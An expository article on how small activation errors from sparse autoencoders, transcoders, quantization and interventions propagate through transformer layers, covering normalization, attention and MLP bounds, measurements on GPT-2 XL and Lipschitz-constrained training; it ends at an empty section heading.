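# How activation errors grow, add up or fade across the layers of a transformer

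## What an activation error is and how it can travel through the layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The vectors between input and output are the model's activations. An activation error, or perturbation, is the difference between an activation in an altered run of the model and the activation the unaltered model would have at the same place on the same text. Each layer's input depends on the outputs of earlier layers, so an error at layer 5 changes the input of layer 6, whose output then changes the input of layer 7. These errors may add up, multiply or fade on the way to the output.

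### The residual stream and the sources of error

A transformer keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and every sublayer adds its output to that vector. A layer has two sublayers: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer as two additions:

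ĥ = h + attention(norm(h))

h′ = ĥ + MLP(norm(ĥ))

Here norm stands for LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescale a vector to a standard size. Each line is one block, made up of a sublayer, its normalization and its skip path, which carries an unchanged copy of the input forward. A block turns x into x + f(norm(x)). This arrangement is called pre-normalization, or pre-norm, because the normalization comes before the sublayer and is off the main path. The original 2017 transformer normalized after the addition instead. This keeps the scale of the main path in check at every block, as *SiameseNorm* (2026) explains, but it also changes the skip copy before it reaches the next block. Most recent language models use pre-norm, and the arithmetic below applies to them.

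Interpretability researchers cause errors when they rebuild activations from simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and a transcoder uses a similar sum to approximate an MLP's output from its input. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. Engineers cause errors when they quantize a model, which means rounding its numbers to fewer bits to save memory and time. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, point out that the perturbations from quantization travel through the whole network and compound with the rounding errors of the arithmetic. Experimenters cause errors on purpose when they delete an attention head's output, add a vector to the residual stream or paste in an activation from another text.

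An intervention at layer 5 introduces a single error, which the later blocks can only pass on, enlarge or reduce. Rounding adds a new error at every block. Using an SAE at one layer is like the intervention, while replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders is more like rounding.

### The error recursion

If a block receives x + δ instead of x, where δ is a small error, its output changes by δ through the skip path, plus the change that δ causes in f(norm(x)). For a small δ, this second change is linear in δ and equals Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of f(norm(x)). The entries of J are the derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number, and they include the effect of the normalization, which is covered in the next section. The error after the block is then (I + J)δ, where the identity matrix I represents the skip path.

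The gain is the size of an error after a stretch of layers divided by its size before. A matrix usually has different gains in different directions. Its singular values are the gains along a set of perpendicular input directions, and the largest singular value is the largest gain in any direction. The Jacobian's singular values describe only small errors around one activation. A large δ may move the activation to where the Jacobian is quite different. For that case mathematicians use the Lipschitz constant, the largest gain a function can have between any two inputs in a given set.

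Now number the blocks, and let εₖ be the fresh error that block k adds through its own rounding or its own faulty reconstruction. The error after block k is

δₖ ≈ (I + Jₖ) δₖ₋₁ + εₖ

so that the new error equals the old one as the block has transformed it, plus the fresh one. Applied from the first block to the last, this makes the final error a sum with one term per block, each term being a fresh error multiplied by the matrices of all the blocks after it. Because attention mixes positions, δ has to cover all token positions together. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, follow a single token instead, as a dynamical system in which depth plays the part of time, and treat what attention brings in from other tokens as an outside input. A calculation of errors on that basis would leave out whatever part of the error travels through the other tokens.

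Budzinskiy and colleagues derive the rounding version of the recursion as an inequality. The size of the error after a block is at most the fresh error plus a factor times the previous size, where the factor is 1 plus a positive term. They assume the worst case at every step, in which the block's response points the same way as the error it receives. Because the factor is always above 1, this kind of bound can limit how much an error grows but cannot show that it fades.

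### An example with 24 blocks

Suppose a model has 24 blocks (the number in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI), each block adds a fresh error of size 0.01, and every block has the same gain for any error that reaches it. The final error then depends on the gain and on whether the fresh errors point the same way:

| Gain per block | Fresh errors all in one direction | Fresh errors in unrelated directions |
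|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.885 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In the additive case, with a gain of 1.0 and a shared direction, the errors add up to 24 × 0.01 = 0.24. With a gain of 1.1 they multiply, and the first block's error alone grows almost ninefold by the end. With a gain of 0.9 the later blocks absorb them, and less than a tenth of the first block's error survives. The totals differ much more in a deeper model. At 48 blocks, the first column would be 0.48, about 9.6 and just under 0.10. In the absorbed case the total cannot pass 0.10 at any depth, because at that size each block removes as much as it adds.

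The right-hand column shows the effect of correlation. Perpendicular errors add like the sides of a right triangle, so 24 of them at gain 1.0 reach 0.01 times the square root of 24, about a fifth of the total for aligned errors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the general rule that L independent vectors of length 1 add up to a length of about √L. Errors that point against each other can cancel. Per-layer error therefore understates the total error of a method that makes the same mistake at every layer and overstates it for a method that makes random mistakes.

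A constant gain is a simplification. Real gains vary by layer and direction, and one network may go through all three cases in a single pass. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracks a perturbation that grows quickly in the first few layers of a language model, levels off in the middle and shrinks in the last ones.

### Absolute and relative error

For three blocks the product of the matrices multiplies out as

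(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses the same expansion to explain why residual networks train well, and the expansion also applies to errors. Without skip paths, only the last term would remain, and an error would vanish if the leading singular values stayed below 1 or explode if they stayed above 1. The skip paths add the first term, I, which carries the original error to the output at full size whatever the other terms do.

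The absolute size of an error can therefore shrink only if some block writes against it. The squared size after a block is

‖δ + Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2 δ·Jδ + ‖Jδ‖²

and this is smaller than ‖δ‖² only when the middle term is negative and outweighs the last. Take a block whose response Jδ is a tenth as large as the error. If the response is perpendicular to the error, the error grows by about half a percent. If it points straight against the error, the gain is 0.9, and the break-even point lies at a cosine of −0.05 between the two. A slight tendency to oppose the error is enough, but it has to be there, since a block that ignores an error passes it on whole.

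Relative error is the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the activation it is added to, so it also falls when the residual stream grows. An error that keeps an absolute size of 0.24 while the stream grows from 1 to 4 drops from 24% to 6% of the stream. The later sublayers receive the smaller relative error, because normalization divides the whole stream, including the error, by the stream's size. For the same reason, growth of the stream lowers the gain of the later blocks. In the bound by Budzinskiy and colleagues, the positive term in the factor shrinks with depth exactly as fast as they assume the stream grows.

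Their experiments show why the choice between absolute and relative error matters. They compared GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, with a double-precision version of it. The trained model's absolute rounding error grew exponentially with depth, though slowly. They then multiplied the weight matrices that write into the residual stream by a constant. With random weights, this multiplied the absolute error by the same constant, while the relative error changed with depth as before. The trained model did the same except for constants between 2 and 5, where the stream itself behaved differently. An absolute error is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the stream.

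### How the residual stream grows with depth

The expansion of the square above also explains why the stream tends to grow, if x replaces δ and the sublayer's output replaces Jδ. Figliolia and Millidge use this to argue that even an update perpendicular to the stream lengthens it, and that in many dimensions successive updates are unlikely to oppose the stream consistently enough to offset the growth. Early in training, when most updates point roughly along the original token vector, the length can rise almost in proportion to the number of layers. Normalization removes one possible limit on this growth, because every sublayer rescales its input and a larger stream therefore does not disturb it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the size of the stream as nearly unconstrained in the forward pass.

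Measurements on trained models mostly show growth, though not at one common rate. In GPT-2 XL the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, which makes it almost five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5. Dhor and Chen also note the growth with depth, and for that reason they do not treat activations from different layers as samples of a single distribution. Csordás and colleagues saw the norm rise rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, with the outputs of the sublayers rising more slowly. As a result, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream is fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. (The main results come from ten mathematics problems, a small sample, though the paper repeats them on other Llama and Qwen models.)

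Theory does not settle how fast the residual stream grows with depth. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that it grows at most linearly if all layers have the same weights, whereas the upper bound in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) allows exponential growth when weight decay, the training penalty on large weights, is too weak to keep the weight matrices small. A real model may stay far below either bound. Designers can also change the growth. Figliolia and Millidge built a model that avoids it, with norms up to 120 times smaller than those of standard models in their comparison. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead uses a learned schedule that amplifies the writes into the stream, and it reports a lower loss than ordinary pre-norm at every size tested, up to 1.3 billion parameters.

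The relative error depends on how both the updates and the errors line up. Suppose, ignoring the starting vector, that each of 24 blocks writes an update of length 1 with an error of length 0.01, so that every write is 1% wrong. If the updates are unrelated and so are the errors, the residual stream reaches a length of about 4.9 and its error about 0.049, so the relative error is still 1%. If the updates share a direction and the errors do not, the relative error falls to 0.2%. If the errors share a direction and the updates do not, it rises to 4.9%.

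The growth of the stream protects against an early error less than the error's shrinking percentage suggests, because it dilutes useful information from early layers just as much. The skip path carries both forward at a constant absolute size, so a later layer that reads an early feature gets the same ratio of feature to error as before. That ratio improves only if some block acts on the two differently. Csordás and colleagues found that, after the first few layers, most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B have outputs with a negative cosine to the stream, which they read as erasing features. The sign flips near the middle. But this cosine is for the whole stream, so it doesn't show whether the erased part was an error.

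### Measures of the same error

Four measures recur in the literature. The L2 distance is the length of the error vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Budzinskiy and colleagues use the largest entry instead. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the original and altered activations. It is 1 when they point in the same direction. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two next-token distributions at the output. It is the average, over the original distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the altered one, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

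An example with two numbers per activation shows how an error can grow by one measure and shrink by another. At an early layer the original activation is (10, 0) and the altered one is (10, 1). At the last layer they are (40, 0) and (40, 2). The L2 distance has doubled from 1 to 2, but the relative error has halved from 10% to 5%, and the cosine has moved closer to 1, from 0.995 to 0.999. Suppose the output layer rescales both final activations to length 1 and chooses between two tokens, with log-odds of 20 times the second entry. The original model then gives each token 50%, the altered model gives one of them 73%, and the KL divergence is 0.12. If the output layer used the first entry instead, the same error would have almost no effect on the prediction. An error can also lower the loss. If the token with 73% is the correct one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

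Real models show the same difference. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), perturbations grew from an L2 size of 5.0 to 123.8 if they changed the activation's direction, and to 38.9 if they changed only its length. Matching two errors on one measure at one layer therefore doesn't ensure that they match on other measures or at other layers.

### Why tracing computation depends on the answer

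Researchers who trace a computation over many layers need to know whether errors fade, add up or multiply. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates them with a sparse set of learned features that can write to later layers as well as their own. They then trace how these features influence one another. If errors fade, the replacement model can run from start to finish and end up near the original output. If they add up, accuracy drops with each further layer, and if they multiply, a small error in an early layer may spoil the rest of the computation. Many groups face this question in practice, since researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have together published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia.

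The usual remedy is to freeze some of the paths and put back what is missing. *what is the functional role of sae errors* describes a pipeline that keeps the attention patterns of the original run, so an error in one layer cannot change where a later layer attends. The pipeline then adds the missing part of each MLP output to the graph as an error node. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects of error nodes, features and input tokens on later features and on the output. With the missing part restored, the output matches the original, but an error node has no interpretation, and how much of the explanation it takes up depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it.

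## Worst-case bounds on error growth

A worst-case bound is an upper limit on the gain that holds for every error and every input in a given set. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such limit. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for fully connected networks. Researchers therefore use looser bounds that are easier to compute. They bound the gain of each part of the network and multiply these bounds, because the worst-case gain of two functions in sequence is at most the product of their separate worst-case gains.

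Suppose that a sublayer in a transformer block, together with its normalization, has Lipschitz constant K. The skip connection carries the error forward unchanged, and the sublayer can add or cancel at most K times that error, so the block multiplies the error by a factor between 1 − K and 1 + K. These factors multiply across blocks. With K = 0.1 in each of 24 blocks, an error ends up between 0.08 and 9.8 times its original size, so a small K limits fading as well as growth. Kim and colleagues use the lower bound to build invertible attention blocks, since with K below 1 two different inputs never produce the same output. When K is 1 or more, the lower bound is zero and only the upper bound limits the error.

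The size of K depends on what normalization, the MLP and attention each do to an error.

### Normalization

RMSNorm divides a vector by its length and multiplies the result by a learned scale. Without the scale, and without the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the Jacobian given by Budzinskiy and colleagues is

J = (1/‖x‖) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The bracket removes the part of an error that lies along x, because that part changes only the length of x, which RMSNorm discards. The rest of the error is divided by ‖x‖.

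If an activation x has length 100 and an error of length 5 is perpendicular to it, normalization scales the activation to length 1 and the error to 0.05. If the activation has length 50, the same error becomes 0.1. At 45 degrees to the activation, the error becomes about 0.035 for the longer activation and 0.071 for the shorter one, and an error that points along the activation disappears. A bound also needs a lower limit on the length of the residual stream, because the factor 1/‖x‖ in the formula grows almost without limit as x approaches zero, and a tiny error can then reverse the direction of the normalized vector.

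LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, so its Jacobian also removes the part of an error that shifts all entries by the same amount. But it divides by the length of the centred vector, which may be much shorter than x. If an activation of length 100 has a component of 80 along the direction in which all entries are equal, the centred vector has length 60. An error of length 5 perpendicular to both that direction and the centred vector then becomes 0.083, instead of the 0.05 that dividing by the length of x would give.

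Budzinskiy and colleagues measure an error by its largest entry, and by this measure normalization can amplify it. The amplification can be large when one coordinate is far larger than the others, as is often the case in trained models. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates. If one of them is 1 and the other 1,599 are 1/39 (about 0.026), then raising the large entry by 0.001 and lowering each small one by 0.001 gives a relative error of 0.1%. Together, the small changes shorten the vector by about 2%, so after normalization the large entry is about 2% too large, and the relative error has grown by a factor of 20.5. In L2 terms, normalization reduces the same error from 2.8% of the activation to 2.0%. When errors are measured by their largest entry, the worst-case amplification is (√d + 1)/2, where d is the number of coordinates, and this factor enters the bound on the whole network at every block.

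### The MLP

An ordinary MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. The slope of GELU, the usual nonlinear function in GPT-2, never exceeds 8/7 in the approximate form that most software uses. The MLP's gain is therefore at most 8/7 times the product of the two matrices' worst-case gains. The bound for a single input can be lower, because neurons whose input is well below zero have almost no slope and their weights add little to the gain.

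Most recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the input together before the last matrix. The value of one projection scales any error in the other. Error amplification therefore grows with the size of the input, and the gated MLP has a finite Lipschitz constant only because normalization limits that size.

### Attention

An error changes the output of an attention head through both the values, which are the vectors the head copies from other tokens, and the attention weights. The head scores each token by the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the token it looks at. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The gain through the values cannot exceed that of the matrix that produces them. The error through the weights is harder to bound,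 because each score is a product of two activations and a small change in a score can alter the whole average.

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant at all if its inputs can have any size. Their argument works with tokens that are single numbers. Let token i be 0. Its scores are then all 0, it attends equally to every token, and its output is their mean. Moving token i slightly away from 0 tilts the weights towards the tokens on one side, and the output changes at the rate

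1/N + a·Var(x)

where N is the number of tokens, a is the product of the query and key weights, and Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, 1 and −1 the rate is 1. With 0, 10 and −10 it is 67, and with 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667. The output is always an average of the tokens and cannot leave the range from −100 to 100, so so steep a slope lasts only over a very short distance. But a Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest point. The same paper proposes a repair, in which the score is the negative squared distance between the query and the key and both come from the same matrix. That version has a finite constant, which grows no faster than the logarithm of N if one measures errors by their largest entry.

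In a real transformer, normalization limits the size of the inputs to attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) proves that on inputs of limited size, the Lipschitz constant of attention is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and the size limit. Similar bounds hold for the masked attention of language models, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The √n rate cannot be improved at reasonable sequence lengths, because some inputs reach it. In experiments with BERT and GPT-2, the gain of attention layers grew like the fourth root of n on text extracts, and like √n only on inputs constructed to be adversarial. At 1,024 tokens, the fourth root is about 5.7 and the square root is 32.

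Attention can increase the L2 norm of an error by a factor of about √n over a sequence of n tokens, even if no position has a larger error than the original. Suppose every token attends to the first one with a weight close to 1, and the first token has an error of size 1. Each of the n outputs then has an error of about 1, so the L2 norm of the error over the whole sequence grows from 1 to about √n.

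Budzinskiy and colleagues measure the largest error at any one position, and their bound on the local gain of a head does not contain n:

‖W_V‖ (1 + S · M · ‖X‖²)

Here ‖W_V‖ is the worst-case gain of the value matrix, M combines the query and key matrices, ‖X‖ is the size of the largest token activation, and S is the sensitivity of the softmax. The 1 accounts for error that passes through the values, and S · M · ‖X‖² accounts for error that changes the attention weights. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on n, for the limit of infinitely many tokens, but it grows exponentially with the square of the token size, and they show by construction that it cannot be much tighter. The two results are compatible because the exponential bound uses a distance averaged over tokens. An error on one rare token adds almost nothing to this distance at the input, but if all tokens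 attend to that token, the error counts in full at the output.

The softmax term S is four times the largest product of two groups' total attention weights, taken over all ways of splitting the tokens into two groups. A head that divides its attention evenly between two tokens has S = 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. A head that puts 99% on one of them has S = 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04. If an error raises one token's score by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1, the evenly divided head goes from 50/50 to 55/45, but the concentrated head only from 99/1 to 99.2/0.8. Trained models usually have concentrated attention, often with most of the weight on the first few tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink. In such heads, errors barely change the attention weights and pass through mainly in the values.

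Concentrated attention protects a head from score errors only while one token is clearly ahead. If two tokens both have a score of 1,000 and a 1% error raises one and lowers the other, the gap becomes 20, and almost all the attention goes to one of them. Softmax is therefore very sensitive to relative errors when its inputs are large.

Concentrated attention also reduces the rounding error from softmax. Softmax adds up one number per token, and the usual worst-case error bound grows with the number of additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, one rounding changes a number by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value (one rounding unit), so the bound for a million tokens is about 6%. If only 100 tokens have more than negligible weight, most of the additions leave the running total unchanged, and Budzinskiy and colleagues get a bound of about 140 rounding units, or 0.0008%. Their argument requires the largest number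 to come early in the sum, as it does with an attention sink on the first tokens. If the head attends mostly to recent tokens, adding in reverse order has the same effect.

### The bound for a whole network

For the whole network, Budzinskiy and colleagues combine these pieces with the recursion of the previous section. They take a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm, give all layers the same weights, and assume that after block m the residual stream at every token has a length of at least c·m^υ. The exponent υ lies between 0, where the stream need not grow, and 1, where it grows in proportion to depth. The gain of block l is then at most 1 + χ·l^(−υ). The constant χ rises with the size of the weight matrices and falls as c rises. For a network with B blocks, the rounding error at the output is at most

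Σₘ Ψₘ · (1 + χ(m+1)^(−υ)) · … · (1 + χB^(−υ))

apart from much smaller terms. Ψₘ is the largest error that block m can add by its own rounding, and the factors after it are the ceilings on the gains of all later blocks. Ψₘ grows in proportion to m. After each block the model rounds the whole stream to the precision in which it stores it, and their upper limit on the length of the stream, which sets the size of this rounding, rises linearly with depth.

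Since 1 + a is never larger than eᵃ, the product of gains is at most e to the power of χ times the sum of the terms l^(−υ). Replacing the sum with an integral gives three cases:

- With υ = 0 the later blocks multiply an error from block m by at most exp(χ(B − m)), which is exponential in depth.
- With υ = ½ the limit is exp(2χ(√B − √m)). This still grows faster than any power of depth, but more slowly than an exponential.
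- With υ = 1 it is (B/m)^χ, a power of depth.

The lengthening stream makes the difference, because normalization divides the same absolute error by a larger number at each block. GPT-2 XL has 96 blocks. The following table gives the product of the ceilings for blocks 2 to 96, and so the largest factor by which they could multiply an error from block 1:

| χ | Stream does not grow | Stream grows like √depth | Stream grows like depth |
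|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,600 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10⁶ | 48.5 |
| 10 | 9 × 10⁹⁸ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10¹² |

Model designers can keep the exponent under control by making the weights that write into the stream smaller in deeper networks. Scaling χ down by 1/B keeps the amplification bounded however the stream behaves, but designers avoid weights that small because they hamper training. If the stream grows like the square root of depth, 1/√B is enough. With χ = 1/√B, for instance, the exponential factor is at most e², about 7.4, at any depth. OpenAI introduced this rule for the initial weights of GPT-2, and it is now standard in models such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The square-root growth it relies on is typical of early training. There is no comparable rule for a stream that grows linearly because its updates keep pushing in one direction. Even if χ is close to zero,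 the bound on the absolute error then grows with the square of depth, because the fresh errors increase from block to block and the bound adds them all up.

The formula also explains the result of the rescaling experiment in the previous section. If the stream's length and the weights that write into it grow by the same factor, the larger weights and the larger c cancel in χ, so the gains stay the same and only the fresh errors scale.

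### The test on GPT-2 XL

Budzinskiy and colleagues compared 32-bit and 64-bit runs of GPT-2 XL on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They tested the model with its trained weights and with random weights scaled by 1/√96 as described above.

χ is far above 1 in both versions. The relevant product of weight-matrix sizes is between 30 and 100 times as large in the trained model as in the random one. Even in the most favourable column of the table, a χ of 10 would let the later blocks multiply a relative rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ by 3 × 10¹², which allows an error about 180,000 times as large as the activation it began on. A trained model that behaved like this could not run in 32-bit arithmetic, but GPT-2 XL routinely does. The paper calls its own bound "practically vacuous". Accounting for the one dominant coordinate in the trained stream lowers the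 weight products considerably, by a factor of about 1,600 (the width of the model) for an MLP with weights of similar size. This brings the trained and random models closer together, but the bound remains far above the measured error.

The theorem predicted the shape of the error growth better than its size, at least for random weights. The predicted absolute error grew as exp(depth^0.4), which corresponds to a residual stream whose length grows as depth^0.6, while the measured error grew as exp(depth^0.24). For the trained model, the theorem predicted growth as a power of depth, but the measured growth was slowly exponential. The authors suspect that this mismatch comes from assuming equal weights in all layers, since the size of trained weights varies with depth. The theorem also greatly overstates the size of the error.

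The trained model's absolute error grows exponentially, but so does the norm of the residual stream, by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. The relative error rises only where the absolute error grows faster than the stream's norm, so exponential growth in the absolute error does not by itself mean that later layers receive worse inputs.

### Training a model to have a small bound

One can also train a model so that the bound stays small, instead of bounding a finished model. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for models with up to 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they changed the residual connections and the attention mechanism, left out activation normalization, and limited the worst-case gain of every weight matrix throughout training. The bound on the whole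 model then follows from adding and multiplying the bounds of its components.

The bounds depend heavily on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. The recent optimizer Muon makes updates whose largest singular value cannot exceed the learning rate η, while weight decay shrinks each matrix by a fraction λη at every step. The matrix's largest singular value w can therefore grow only until the two balance, at w = (1 − λη)w + η, which gives w = 1/λ. The more common AdamW does not limit the size of its updates in this way. In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, the team reached lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds with Muon than with AdamW. They also developed a method that reduces only the singular values near a chosen maximum and leaves small ones almost unchanged.

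The certified constants and accuracies came out as follows:

| Model | Certified constant | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters, Shakespeare text | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters, web text | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters, web text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Ordinary baseline, web text | none | 39.4% |

With the Lipschitz constant below 10, an error of 0.01 at the input can grow to at most 0.1 at the output, whatever its direction, but the model loses almost half of its accuracy. At full accuracy the bound is 10²⁶⁴, which excludes no error that could occur. Yet that model's activations are small. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from its worst case.

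Good language models surely need some sensitivity, since a single "not" can change what should come next, but the loss of accuracy does not prove that they need high gains. The training method limits the certified bound, which may be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. It could therefore exclude a model whose true constant is modest but whose component bounds have a large product, and the experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy is due to this.

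In one direct comparison of two image classifiers without attention, the network with the lower bound was also less sensitive to perturbations. Both were MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and both classified 45% of the clean images correctly, but their certified constants were 15.2 and 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images with deliberately harmful (adversarial) perturbations, the classifier with the smaller constant kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. This is only one pair of networks, but the result fits the theory, and worst-case bounds are meant for perturbations of this kind.

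The same theory covers rounded weights and altered activations. Newhouse and colleagues point out that when two parts of a network run in sequence, the output's sensitivity to the early part's weights depends on the later part's input gain. The sum over blocks above has the same structure, but here the new error comes from a fault in the weights.

### How the bounds come to exceed measured errors

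Multiplying the blocks' worst-case gains assumes that the error leaving each block points in the direction that the next block amplifies most. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next matrix multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each has a worst-case gain of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, but together they leave every error unchanged. For 24 such pairs in sequence, the bound is 10⁴⁸ and the true gain is still 1.

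The worst-case bound can also be loose for a single block. Suppose that a block's full matrix, including the skip path, has 1,600 singular values, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 0.5. The bound then allows an error to grow tenfold. But an error in a random direction has only a tiny component along the amplified direction. Its typical gain is the root mean square of the singular values, about 0.56, so such an error typically shrinks by almost half.

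This typical gain doesn't always hold in a deeper stack. If the next block amplifies the same direction as this one, this block has already turned the error partly towards that direction. A random error is about 2.5 times its original size after two such blocks and 25 times after three, and from then on it grows tenfold per block, which is the worst-case rate. If each block amplifies a different, unrelated direction, the error keeps shrinking by nearly half per block. The two stacks have identical bounds at every depth because a product of worst-case gains doesn't depend on which directions the blocks amplify. Distinguishing them requires computing the Jacobians of actual models or passing errors through those models.

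The bounds depend on the length of the stream, the concentration of attention and the scale of the writing weights. Because these quantities reflect how the blocks work, they also affect typical errors, as rescaling GPT-2 XL confirmed for the writing weights. The bounds are also the only results here that cover an error chosen by an adversary. For a rounding error, or for the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder misses, a bound of 10⁴⁰ allows the error to grow, stay the same size or disappear completely.

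## Layer Jacobians with random weights and after training

A layer's Jacobian shows which directions the layer amplifies, information that the worst-case bounds leave out. For a network with random weights, researchers can predict the average gain from theory without computing any Jacobians. For a trained model, they compute each layer's Jacobian and study the matrices individually or as a product.

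### The average gain

The square of a random error's typical gain is the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries divided by the number of dimensions, so calculating it doesn't require the singular values. Researchers who study signal propagation, meaning how activations and errors move through a network before training, also average this squared gain over random draws of the weights. They call the result the averaged partial Jacobian norm, where "partial" means that it covers the stretch from one layer to another. Backpropagation multiplies by the same matrices in reverse order, so the norm also measures how gradients grow, which is why much of the theory exists.

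In a plain deep network without skip paths, the average squared gain per layer settles at a constant that depends on the variance of the weights. If this constant is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where errors shrink exponentially and two slightly different inputs end up with nearly the same activation. If it is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where small errors grow exponentially until the nonlinear functions limit them. At exactly 1, the network is critical. With squared gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 per layer, a random error of size 1 has a typical size of 0.07, 1 and 10.8, respectively, after 50 layers.

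The Lyapunov exponent expresses this growth or fading as a rate, the average over layers of the logarithm of the gain. It is negative when an error fades and positive when it grows. The logarithm is needed because gains multiply from layer to layer. If an error doubles at every odd layer and halves at every even one, the average gain is 1.25, but the average logarithm is 0 and the error is back to its original size after every two layers.

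Strictly, the exponent is a limit for infinite depth. A real model has a finite-time exponent, which varies with the input and the direction of the error. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) cites work on small MLPs by Storm and colleagues (2024), who found the largest exponents along the boundaries between classes. Training moved the exponents towards zero.

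### Random transformers with and without LayerNorm

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates the average squared gain for transformers with skip paths. The calculation assumes Gaussian random weights, a very wide network, tokens of equal length at equal angles to each other, and attention that spreads evenly over all tokens. Under these assumptions an attention block hardly changes the size of a random error, because the errors on different tokens mostly cancel when a head averages them. An MLP block responds with a vector that is on average perpendicular to the error, and it multiplies the squared size of the error by

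1 + s/q

where s depends on the scale of the MLP's random weights and q is the mean squared entry of the residual stream. LayerNorm is the source of the division by q.

The stream also grows in a deep network, because each MLP block adds s to q and each attention block adds another constant, a. After b layers, q is about b(s + a), and the factor for the next MLP block is 1 + ζ/b, with ζ = s/(s + a). The product of these factors grows as b^ζ, a power of depth whose exponent cannot exceed 1. For the default weights of the vision transformer (an image classifier) in Alekseev's experiments, ζ is 2/3.

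The worst-case bound for a stream whose length grows like the square root of depth was exponential in the square root of depth. The average is much lower because it adds each block's response at a right angle to the error, while the bound assumes that the response and the error point in the same direction.

Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a tanh-shaped function, steep near zero and flat elsewhere, applied to each entry of the stream. As the stream grows, fewer entries fall in the steep part, but those that do keep their full slope. The average squared slope therefore falls only as 1/√q, while LayerNorm's falls as 1/q. The factor per MLP block becomes 1 + c/√b for some constant c, and the product grows as exp(2c√b), faster than any power of depth. Alekseev, following earlier work on residual networks, calls this regime subcritical.

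The leading terms of the two formulas, with the default weights, give the following growth between layer 10 and layer 128:

| Before each sublayer | Random error | Residual stream | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | × 2.3 | × 3.6 | × 0.65 |
| The function erf, similar to tanh | × 7.6 | × 3.6 | × 2.1 |

With LayerNorm, the squared error grows as b^ζ and the squared length of the stream grows as b. So a single early error in a deep random transformer of this kind grows in absolute size but not relative to the stream. The Lyapunov exponent tends to zero in both designs, because the logarithm of the error grows more slowly than depth, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

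Alekseev compared the theory with Jacobians from randomly initialized vision transformers of 128 layers, run on small photographs. In the middle and deep layers, theory and measurement typically differed by a factor of less than 1.25. The fit was worst with large attention weights, because they strengthen the error shared between tokens, which the simple version of the theory leaves out. In short training runs, the erf models learned more slowly as they got deeper and failed to converge beyond a certain depth, while the LayerNorm models learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. Alekseev did not test language models.

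### The distance between two tokens

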